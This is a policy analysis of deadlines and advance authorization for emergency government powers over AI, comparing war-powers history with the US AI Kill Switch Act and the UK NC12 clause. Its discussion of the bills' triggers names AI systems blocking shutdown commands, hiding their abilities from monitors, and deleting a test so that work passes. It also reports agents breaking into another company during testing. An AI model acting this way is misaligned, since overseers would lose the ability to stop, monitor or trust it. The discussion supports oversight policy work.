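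The 40 emergencies are weaker evidence against a confirmation rule than they appear. Members who support an emergency, or do not care about it, have no reason to spend time on a vote when it continues without one. Most are also the basis for sanctions against foreign governments and individuals, which many members want to keep. If the powers expired without a vote, their supporters would have to organize one. The Kansas and Michigan legislatures both voted in time in 2020, though Michigan's only just did.

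Those two cases were also favorable, since nobody could overlook the pandemic. A confirmation rule would probably produce votes on the largest AI emergencies, but emergency powers would lapse in many of the smaller ones. Some lapses would be harmless, because the danger had passed or the order had never been justified. A lapse would be dangerous if the threat was serious but few members understood it, such as a stolen model that an attacker had not yet used. The powers could then expire before any damage occurred that would persuade members to confirm them.

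## Whether deadlines end emergency powers in practice

A deadline checks emergency powers only if the powers stop when it passes. The US record is mixed. The best-known deadline, the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized fighting, did not end the 2026 war with Iran, which was still going on in late November. But in September 2025, a 30-day limit on the President's control of the police in Washington, D.C., ended that control on time. The outcomes differed partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because different people had to obey them.

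### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto, after years of military escalation in Vietnam. According to JURIST's *The 60-Day Clock Is Still Running* (2026), the resolution was meant to ensure that Congress and the President jointly made any decision to send forces into hostilities.

The Resolution requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The President must then stop using those forces within 60 calendar days unless Congress has declared war or specifically authorized the action. The 60 days run from the date of the report or the date it was due, whichever is earlier, so a President who takes the full 48 hours to report can use the forces for 62 days after sending them in. The President can take up to 30 more days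 only by certifying in writing that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

The limit applies even if Congress doesn't vote. Its inaction counts as a refusal, so that a President can't keep a war going merely by vetoing a resolution to end it.

However, the rule only requires the President to stop, and does not cut off money or cancel military orders. It also leaves "hostilities" undefined, although the House committee that wrote the bill had a definition. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) explains that the committee chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict". The committee's report said that hostilities included a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a clear and present danger of fighting. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition, under which US units had to be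 exchanging fire with an enemy.

### The letter of 1 May 2026

The first strikes on Iran took place on 28 February 2026. President Trump reported them to Congress on 2 March, which put the deadline at 1 May. On 7 April he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended, and on 13 April the US Navy began a blockade of Iranian ports.

On 30 April, the day before the deadline, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026). The same day, the Senate rejected a resolution to end the war by 50 votes to 47. On 1 May, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities begun on 28 February "have terminated". Members of Congress had already gone home, according to Fox News'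 *Congress ignores key deadline as Republicans ready 'restraint' on Trump's war* (2026).

The argument has some merit. The Resolution requires the President to end a use of force within 60 days, and a President who arranges a lasting truce on day 36 has arguably done so. It would be odd to require a vote to authorize a war that had already ended.

The war did not appear to be over. On the day he sent the letter, Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war". The Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war during the Civil War, and executive lawyers took the same view during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A US destroyer had also disabled an Iranian-flagged ship with gunfire on 19 April, and marines had seized it, so the letter's claim about exchanges of fire was doubtful even under the executive's narrow definition.

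Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, adds that the 60-day rule applies even without an exchange of fire if forces are in a situation where hostilities are imminent. The executive has long understood this to mean a serious risk from hostile fire. More than 50,000 US service members were in the region, and the letter itself described the threat from Iran as significant.

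On 4 May the United States began escorting merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, and Hegseth called the escorts "separate and distinct" from the bombing campaign. But earlier administrations that treated clashes as separate had sent Congress a new report after each clash. As of 8 May, the Trump administration had not publicly done so for the blockade, the seized ship or the escorts. It seemed to be treating the escorts as a new operation to end the old count without starting another.

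### From May to December

Some officials openly treated the conflict as having lasted more than 60 days. On 3 June, government watchdogs announced a legally required review of the war (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*), while the administration still maintained that hostilities had concluded.

On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to make the ceasefire last. Both chambers then passed a concurrent resolution telling the President to stop the war, but on 24 June, a day after that vote, the Senate rejected a joint resolution that would have been binding if enacted. Two Republicans switched sides, arguing that this left room for negotiations, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026).

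After Iran attacked merchant ships, US forces struck Iran again on 7 July. Trump's new report to Congress was dated 10 July, three days later, although the law allows 48 hours. He called the strikes "defensive" and "limited" but did not say when they would end. The letter started a new 60-day period (The Straits Times, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). On 13 July he reimposed the blockade.

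In *'Not How It Works'*, on the blog of the antiwar site Antiwar.com, Wilkins (2026) quoted a conservative who objected that the Resolution gives no President a "free" 60 days. IANS reported in *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) that senators of both parties asked whether the administration was restarting the deadline to get around Congress.

Hegseth had said that the clock "pauses or stops", but a pause and a stop lead to different deadlines. By 7 April, 36 of the 60 days had passed. If the ceasefire had only paused the count, 24 days would have remained when fighting resumed.

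| Effect of the ceasefire on the count | Deadline |
|---|---|
| None: the count kept running | 1 May |
| A pause from 7 April to 7 July | 31 July |
| An end to the first count, with a second starting in July | About 8 September |

Congress had not authorized the war by any of these dates. On 15 September, a week after the latest of them, the House voted for a third time to end the war, according to Associated Press' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). The Senate did not agree, and it rejected another resolution in November despite Republican frustration with the war after the party's midterm losses, CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (2026) reported. On 24 November, 269 days after the first strikes, Anderson described the administration as still pursuing the war.

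The deadline did have some effect. Senator Susan Collins of Maine changed her vote on 30 April because she thought that fighting past the 60th day without authorization would be illegal. Anderson argues more generally that Presidents reduce or reshape operations so that they can claim to comply, because an open breach would invite lawsuits and make Congress less willing to pay for the war. That may well be true, but it is hard to test with Iran because Trump ordered the ceasefire more than three weeks before the deadline and had plenty of other reasons to want one.

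### Libya and the boats

The Iran letter accepted that hostilities had begun and claimed that they were over. In 2011 President Barack Obama's lawyers tried something bolder, which was to keep bombing Libya and deny that this amounted to hostilities at all. They relied on four features of the campaign:

- US forces had a limited mission in support of NATO allies.
- They faced little danger, since there were no US ground troops.
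- There was little risk of escalation.
- The United States was using limited means, mostly strikes on air defenses and by drones.

The administration had reported the same campaign to Congress under the Resolution, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with the new reading. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then led by the President's party, approved a text declaring that the operations were hostilities. The campaign still continued until October, more than five months past the 60-day mark.

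In November 2025 the Trump administration used similar reasoning for its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. A senior official said that drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans. Just Security points out that the administration had reported the first such strike in September, which it could only have done because it then considered the strike to be hostilities.

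Under both arguments, whether hostilities exist depends on the danger to Americans and very little on what happens to the people under attack. An official could interpret an AI statute in much the same way. If the time limit applied to "disruptive" orders, for example, the official might count only disruption to the government.

### Two deadlines written as lapse clauses

Section 740 of the District of Columbia Home Rule Act lets the President direct the city's mayor to provide police services for federal purposes in an emergency. The services may last no more than 30 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution extending them. President Trump used the power for the first time on 11 August 2025, after declaring a crime emergency. He soon talked of asking Congress for a long extension, and suggested that he would not need Congress if he declared a national emergency.

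Congress was in recess until 2 September, and neither chamber voted on an extension. The President's control of the police ended on 10 September. Nobody argued that a quiet week had paused the countdown to the deadline, or that the police had stopped providing "services".

By the deadline, the President needed the power much less. On 2 September Mayor Muriel Bowser had ordered city agencies to keep coordinating with federal officers, with no end date. The National Guard also stayed, because the President commands the District's Guard under other laws, which have no 30-day limit. Less than a week after the deadline, Trump threatened to declare a new emergency if the city's police stopped cooperating with immigration officers. Section 740 doesn't say how soon after one emergency a President may declare another.

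The other example is section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the President charge up to 15% on imports for 150 days to correct a serious balance-of-payments deficit, and only an act of Congress can extend the charge. No President had used it until 20 February 2026, when Trump invoked it within hours of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. A 10% tariff took effect four days later, and the 150 days were due to run out in late July.

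Asking Congress for an extension would have been risky, since the House had voted nine days before the ruling to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. But on the day Trump announced the new tariff, he also announced investigations under section 301 of the same Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices with no 150-day limit. Officials therefore had five months to prepare a replacement before the deadline. Section 122 also does not expressly ban letting a tariff lapse and proclaiming another.

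The police case is the better evidence that a lapse clause can end a power on time, while the tariff case better shows how easily a President can plan around one. The police power was also easier to end than a war because the President needed help from people outside the federal government. When the Attorney General tried to put a federal official in charge of the city's police on 14 August, the District sued, and she withdrew most of the order the next day. In a war the President commands the troops directly, and courts have usually refused to hear challenges.

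An order against an AI developer would resemble the police case in this respect. A company that had lost the right to sell its product would have an obvious injury and could sue as soon as the deadline passed. It could also switch the model back on and leave the government to sue. To make that safe, the statute should bar punishment for running a system after an order against it has expired. Even so, a company that depended on federal contracts might keep a model offline rather than anger the White House, so customers should probably be able to sue too.

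### Five ways an AI deadline could fail

#### Redefining the trigger word

Suppose a statute lets officials "suspend" a model for 30 days. On the 30th day, they could allow it back only if the developer cleared each customer with the Commerce Department, and call this supervised access. If each clearance took two months, the model would still be unavailable to almost everyone.

Drafters can prevent this by defining the restriction by its effect. The limit might cover any order, condition or instruction, whatever its name, that stops a person from training, running or offering an AI system, or delays them in doing so. The definition needs to be in the statute, because the executive ignored the one that Congress left in a committee report in 1973. The statute should also bar officials from reclassifying a measure they have already reported as an emergency measure. That rule would have blocked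 the argument about the boats. A definition this wide would also catch trivial instructions, such as a request to delay a release overnight, so it should probably exempt delays of a day or two.

#### Pausing the count

In June 2026 the government restored some users' access to Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the export controls. Under a 30-day limit, an official who wanted more time could have argued that the suspension ended with the first approvals, or that the days the company and the government spent negotiating didn't count toward the limit.

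A short clause would deal with this: "The powers end 30 calendar days after the first order, whether or not an order was in force on every day." Officials might then refuse to relax an order early because they fear they couldn't reimpose it. The law should therefore let them suspend a model, restore it and suspend it again as often as necessary within the same 30 days.

#### Declaring again

The Reagan administration was the first to restart the 60-day clock, during its clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. It reported each exchange of fire as a separate incident and sometimes told Congress it considered the matter closed. It did this for at least ten months. President Biden's reports on strikes against militias in Iraq and Syria followed the same pattern.

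If a 30-day limit applied to "a model", officials could easily restart it. They could suspend an AI model for 29 days, restore it for a weekend and suspend it again over a slightly different jailbreak. They could also use a new version as an excuse, and developers release new versions every few months. It would be safer to limit suspensions to a total of 30 days in any 12 months for the same developer and the same kind of danger, counting all versions together.

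But the law must leave some room for a second order, because a real danger can return. The ARTICLE ONE Act would ban a new declaration over the same circumstances for the rest of the president's term, which is too rigid for a technology that changes this fast. A statute could instead allow a second order based on facts that arose after the first one ended, require officials to list those facts, and give them only seven days before a vote. A judge can usually tell whether a listed fact is new, even though the judge may not be able to decide whether an AI system threatens the country.

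#### Switching statutes

On day 30 of an emergency order, the Commerce Department could issue an export control, like the one it used in June, with the same practical effect as the order. To prevent this, the new statute would have to bar officials from imposing substantially the same restriction on the same facts under any other law once an order lapses, unless Congress approves.

A ban that wide would go too far, because a deadline is often meant to move officials from an emergency power to an ordinary one. Section 301 requires an investigation and public comment before a tariff, so importers had more protection under it than under section 122. The ban should cover only powers that officials can use without first giving the developer notice, evidence and a chance to reply. That would prevent a repeat of the June letter without restricting ordinary regulation. It would also help to list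 the main laws by name, including the export-control statute and IEEPA, because a court might hesitate to read a general phrase as limiting a President's powers over foreign affairs.

#### Finishing before the deadline

An executive can also avoid the vote by ending an order before the deadline, and still keep whatever the developer has conceded. This would have been possible in June under a 30-day limit. A shorter limit would subject more orders to a vote, but officials could always shorten the orders to match.

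A statute can reduce what the executive gains from this by requiring a public report, within ten days of the end of every order, that lists anything the developer agreed to while the order was in force. It could also make those promises lapse after 30 days unless the developer renews them in writing while no order is in force. These rules would not cover a threat made by telephone, because there would be no order to report. The statute could require developers to disclose such calls to a congressional committee, though a company that had just given in to a threat might be reluctant to.

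Reformers have proposed similar repairs for the War Powers Resolution. At a May 2026 meeting summarized in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, suggested a much shorter deadline, a definition of hostilities, a stronger cutoff of funds and a right to sue. The participants doubted that Congress could pass a full overhaul soon, so an AI statute should include such protections from the start.

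### When Congress cannot agree

Closing every gap strengthens the opposite complaint, that a deadlock in Congress may let a deadline end a power the country needs.

The Iran votes show how this could happen. On 30 April, 50 senators voted against ending the war. If all of them had been willing to authorize it, they could have done so with the Vice President's tie-breaking vote, as long as nobody could filibuster. But voting against a withdrawal is easier than voting for a war, and Fox News reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, saw little desire among Republicans to act on the deadline. Under a strict lapse clause, the war might have ended on 1 May even though neither chamber had voted to end it.

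The threat of a lapse might instead have produced a better authorization. Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was working on one that would have required measures of success and conditions for leaving. The Senate's leaders refused to fast-track it because the Resolution's cutoff for introducing such measures had passed on 1 April, when the bombing continued and most members did not know whether they would need an authorization. An AI statute with a 30-day limit should let members introduce a confirming resolution on any day and guarantee a vote on it.

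A guaranteed vote stops leaders from keeping a popular measure off the floor. It does not help a measure that lacks a majority in one chamber, and in that case the deadline ends the emergency powers as intended. Members may be wrong about a technical danger they do not understand, as supporters of a strong executive can fairly point out, but the President may be wrong too, and a lapse at least leaves time to come back with better evidence.

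The harm a lapse would do depends on whom the order restrains. If an order tells a developer to keep its own model offline, the developer can put it back on sale within an hour of the lapse, though it would also be blamed for any harm that followed. If an order tells cloud companies to refuse to run a model that criminals have stolen, most of them would keep refusing after it expired because they don't want to help the thieves. A lapse would do the most harm when someone has a strong motive to disobey the order and the damage it prevents is irreversible. A ban on publishing the files that make up a dangerous model is one example, because a vote to restore the ban a week later would be useless if the files were already public.

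Letting the President extend an order if Congress has not voted in time would give the President's allies a reason to prevent the vote, and the deadline would be no more effective than the one in the War Powers Resolution. Ending the powers in stages would be better. A shutdown order might expire on day 30, while duties to keep records, report incidents and withhold the files from publication lasted another 30 days. The Resolution's extension similarly gives a President extra time only to bring the troops home safely. Trump does not appear to have used it in May, perhaps because it would have committed him to withdrawing.

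## Granting emergency powers in advance

Congress can avoid voting under pressure by voting before an emergency. A pre-authorization is a statute that names the event that unlocks special powers (the trigger), the official who decides whether it has happened, the actions that official may take and the limits on them. When the event happens, the official makes an emergency finding and acts without waiting for a vote. This suits decisions that cannot wait more than a few hours, such as cutting off an AI agent in the middle of an attack.

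The drawback is that legislators must describe a danger before they have seen it. The main American proposal of 2026 would not have covered one of the two incidents its sponsors cited in its favor, and might not have covered the other.

### How much Congress may hand over

The Supreme Court has seldom agreed with opponents of standby powers, who often object that Congress is giving away its constitutional power to legislate. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers challenged a law that let in sugar, coffee, tea, molasses and hides free of duty, but told the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he judged unfair. Congress had already fixed the rates that would then apply. The Court held that the President was not making law, because he only decided whether the facts met a condition Congress had set. An AI statute could follow this pattern by fixing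 the consequence, such as a ten-day suspension, and leaving an official to decide whether the condition is met.

*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) allowed more discretion. Congress had let the President raise or lower a duty by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad, and Calvin Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. It has found that a law failed this test only twice, both times in 1935. In one of those cases, *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, Congress had let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas without specifying when he should.

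The Court applied the test leniently again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It voted six to three to uphold a fund that charges telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service, even though Congress had set no dollar limit on the charges. The dissenters wanted much stricter rules on delegation. Even so, a statute that defined an AI incident and required a proportionate response would very probably survive.

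### Why the wording has to be specific

A greater legal risk is that a court will rule that Congress never granted the power an official has used. This happened in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs. IEEPA lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 6-3 majority that those two words could not support a power to tax any import at any rate for any length of time. The Act does not mention tariffs, and no earlier President had used it to impose them.

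The six justices reached this result in different ways. Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an official has a power of vast economic and political importance. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. A lawyer defending an AI order would therefore need clear words in the statute to satisfy either group.

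If Congress let an official "take any measure necessary" against a dangerous AI system, a court might accept a short suspension of one model under that phrase but reject a nationwide halt to training or the seizure of a data center. The ruling on IEEPA tariffs is a limited guide, because it concerned taxation, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, and because IEEPA expressly lets Presidents prohibit some transactions. A ban on foreign access to a model would fit IEEPA's text better than a tariff did. But a statute would be safer if it listed each drastic measure.

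Officials who lack a specific power tend to stretch a general one. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before the ruling, listed IEEPA and the Defense Production Act among the more promising options, but warned that using the Defense Production Act to restrain AI development would be unprecedentedly aggressive. Presidents have mostly used that Act to increase production, such as of masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. The memorandum also notes that export controls generally don't cover freely available software. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would therefore be of little use against a model whose files were already on the internet.

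### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to order a shutdown.

The Act applies to systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, "such technology" could mean the particular system, which would exempt every new model until at least the following January. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had earned nothing in 2025. A court would probably read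 the phrase to mean the company's AI business as a whole, but Congress could easily make that explicit.

Within 90 days the Secretary must write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The Secretary must also consider requiring milder tools, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Even if this rule had applied, the report would not have been due until 4 August.

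**The trigger.** The Secretary must determine, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds, and none counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate trials of a system's weaknesses:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
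- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary may then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has obeyed, which officials then check. After a hearing, a company that disobeys can be fined up to $20 million a day. A company earning $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to comply, although the Attorney General could also go to court.

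An odd provision excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. So if a software fault made a kill switch fail in an emergency, the company might not have broken any rule.

**Challenging the order.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. Under this procedure, the company that received the June order late on a Friday afternoon would have had until Sunday evening to file and could have waited until the next Friday for a reply. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and does not mention suspending the order during the review, though the judges could probably suspend it under their general powers.

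The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the order and the company. The bill as introduced sets no deadline for the report and does not require it to include evidence against the finding. The order has no expiry date, and the bill provides for no vote to approve or end it. Congress could therefore end an order only by passing a new law, which the President could veto.

### What the trigger catches and what it misses

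The Act would work well in some cases. Suppose a developer sells banks an agent that handles payments, and one bank's staff tell it to stop after a series of strange transfers. The agent blocks the command. This is a covered incident even if nobody has lost money yet, and the Secretary could suspend the agent at every bank the same afternoon. But the Secretary would first have to hear about it, probably from the bank, because the company has 15 days to report.

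The July attack is much harder to fit under the bill. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a judge could accept either argument. The definition of a covered company is a second obstacle, because the research prototype that led the attack was unreleased and so had no outside users or revenue.

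*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill as an answer to this attack. However, the introduced text has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. Excluding tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment would be a small change that covers similar cases.

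The Act would not have covered the June case, because it allows an order only after an incident. Officials feared what attackers might do with the jailbreak of Fable 5, but nobody had died, the model had not resisted a shutdown, and no known damage had occurred. The sponsors complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, but under their bill it would have had to do so again. The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill only in the passage on what tools companies should keep ready.

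Letting officials act on a danger before it causes harm could fix this, but they would need a way to recognize the danger, such as a failed safety test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes two competing proposals from developers (Khan, 2026). On 2 June, OpenAI suggested that a federal body should test the most capable models before release but have no power to block them. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if a model failed. But Khan warns that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials who relied on a disputed test would face the complaint Anthropic made in June, that the evidence did not justify the order.

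The Act's trigger is also too broad in one respect. The fourth category requires no death, damage or even a near miss, so the $100 million figure, which looks like the main safeguard against trivial orders, would not apply. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to fix a bug and the agent deletes the test that detected it. The agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, on a real project. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have many incidents like this, so a Secretary who disliked a particular developer could nearly always find one to cite. The order would still have to be proportionate, so a court ought to reject a shutdown over a deleted test.

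### A British proposal with a debate but no approving vote

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power as a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for companies that run essential services and data centers. The campaign group ControlAI says in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the clause. Eleven other MPs from several parties backed the clause, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

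The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out a three-part trigger. The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe that an important network has been compromised, that an AI system running in a data center caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The harm need not have happened yet. The clause covers both people misusing an AI system and systems acting on their own.

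Ministers could then have ordered the shutdown of the AI system or the whole data center. Within seven days they would have had to lay a report before Parliament and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. But the clause required no vote after the debate, so an order would have continued whatever members said. The Civil Contingencies Act is stricter because regulations made under it lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them.

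| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State, after ministers have made regulations |
| Required event | An AI incident that has already occurred | A compromised network that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Main target | Large AI developers | Data centers and the AI systems they run |
| Report to legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days |
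| Debate | Not required | In each House, as soon as practicable |
| Approving vote or expiry date | Neither | Neither |

NC12 covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A system still in development would not normally meet that condition, although Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, told the public that the clause would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The clause also left it to ministers to create the powers by regulations, which they might never have made.

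The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026, four days after the US order against Anthropic (Hansard, 2026). Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, supported it, saying that governments must be able to switch off AI systems that escape human control and that at present they could not. She also said that an operator would have an immediate right to a High Court review. NC12 expressly gives that right only after ministers step in because they suspect an operator of breaking the rules, although a company could presumably challenge a shutdown order through ordinary judicial review.

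The government had a large majority and could defeat any amendment it opposed. It defeated another amendment that day, on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons passed the bill the same afternoon without NC12.

#### From the Lords to a different clause

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the House of Lords and called a shutdown power a safety net, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

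This argument is reasonable for a model that runs on American servers, which a British minister could not switch off. It is weaker if the attack comes from a data center in Britain, because shutting down that data center might stop the attack for a few hours, and even that would help defenders. It is also weaker in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, though American officials could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

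The government then announced other measures on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations would set out the details after consultation with industry.

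Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described the new clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalize those that refused. She complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it, on the following Monday. Her article is a critic's opinion piece, and a power to inspect is much milder than a power to shut down. But her complaint about timing was reasonable. The usual reason for legislating before an emergency is to give members time to think, and they won't have that time if ministers add the most important clause at the end.

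The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would require regulated companies to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, while the AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days. Prompt notice could do more for a fast response than a shutdown power would, because ministers cannot act against an attack they haven't heard about.

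### When Congress could not agree in advance

Legislators can also fail to agree on emergency powers in advance. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973-74, Congress told the President to prepare a plan for rationing gasoline. Both chambers had to approve the plan beforehand so that it would be ready if supplies failed again. President Jimmy Carter submitted one in March 1979, after the revolution in Iran had cut oil exports. In May, when drivers in California were already waiting in long lines for fuel, the Senate approved the plan 58-39, but the House rejected it 246-159 the next day.

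Members were voting only on a plan to keep in reserve, but it specified how much gasoline drivers in each state would get, so they could see that their own constituents might lose. Carter had changed the allotments to satisfy some states, which left less for others. Members who rejected the plan avoided blame for an unpopular scheme and could hope the country would never need it.

Congress solved the problem that November by no longer requiring its own approval. A new plan would stand unless Congress passed a joint resolution against it, and the President could veto that resolution, so Congress gave up much of its control. A second plan took effect on those terms in 1980, though no President ever used it.

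An AI statute would raise similar disputes if it specified who should lose access first. Hospitals, banks, power companies and the developers' largest customers would all ask for exemptions. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids these arguments by leaving the choice to the Secretary. This makes the bill easier to pass, but Congress would not have decided one of the hardest questions in a real shutdown.

### What Congress gains by acting early

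Supporters of pre-authorization usually argue first that it lets officials act quickly. The June order weakens their case a little, because officials issued it within a day under an existing law. But that law was a poor fit, since an order about foreign access ended up cutting off everyone. A law written for AI can let officials act both quickly and more narrowly than they could by improvising. In June, they might have disabled only the model's ability to search for software flaws.

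Granting powers in advance can also protect companies. If a statute lists the permitted actions and requires a written finding, a developer can tell a lawful order from a demand with no legal force. Officials could still threaten a company informally, as they did in June, but the company would know what they could do if it refused. This protection depends on a clear trigger. A company could not use the loss-of-control clause in the AI Kill Switch Act to predict when an order might come.

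Early legislation also gives companies time to prepare. NC12 would have required data centers to install shutdown equipment, keep secure lines to the government and hold regular exercises. Ward told the Commons that the cost would be minimal compared with the losses from a major cyberattack, though she gave no estimate. An operator who has practiced a shutdown is less likely to switch off a hospital's records by mistake. But the equipment also creates a risk, because an attacker who got control of the shutdown line could turn off the data center. That is a good reason to require a person at the company to check the order and carry it out.

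The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters favored requiring developers to have a reliable way to shut down their systems. The result suggests public support for the bill's technical requirement, which is its less contentious half, but doesn't show that voters want a cabinet secretary to decide when to shut systems down.

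### Triggers that age and powers that stay

A definition that works in 2026 may be useless by 2029. If the price of computing power halves, a developer can use twice as much before reaching the Act's $100 million threshold, and a system that would be covered today could fall outside the Act. The Act therefore requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. It doesn't provide for updates to the list of incidents, which may become outdated just as fast.

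Annual updates are also harder than they sound. Khan notes that binding rules normally require public notice, comment and a reasoned explanation, and that regulated companies often know more than the regulator. Her example is a 2022 law requiring reports of cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies had to report. It would be better to define the trigger mainly by effects, such as an AI system's unauthorized entry into another company's network, because effects change less than prices or technical methods.

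Critics also fear that a power granted for one danger will remain available for others. The history of US emergency law supports this fear. Roosevelt closed the banks and Trump imposed tariffs under laws that Congress had passed for other purposes, and importers paid the tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court struck them down. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, so a President in 2050 could use it against technology that today's Congress has not foreseen.

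Congress could respond by making the statute itself expire after, say, four years, as it already does with the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Periodic renewal mainly guarantees that members will look at the law again and that officials will have to explain how they have used it. It does not reliably narrow a power. According to the memorandum on existing authorities, Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense".

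Another objection is that an early vote can replace later scrutiny. Once Congress has approved a shutdown power, a President can answer any complaint about an order by pointing out that Congress authorized it. Ministers may also be able to weaken the safeguards afterwards. One clause of the British bill would let the Secretary of State use regulations to change the rules for consultation and parliamentary scrutiny of a code of practice. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a proposal by Lord Clement-Jones to remove that clause.

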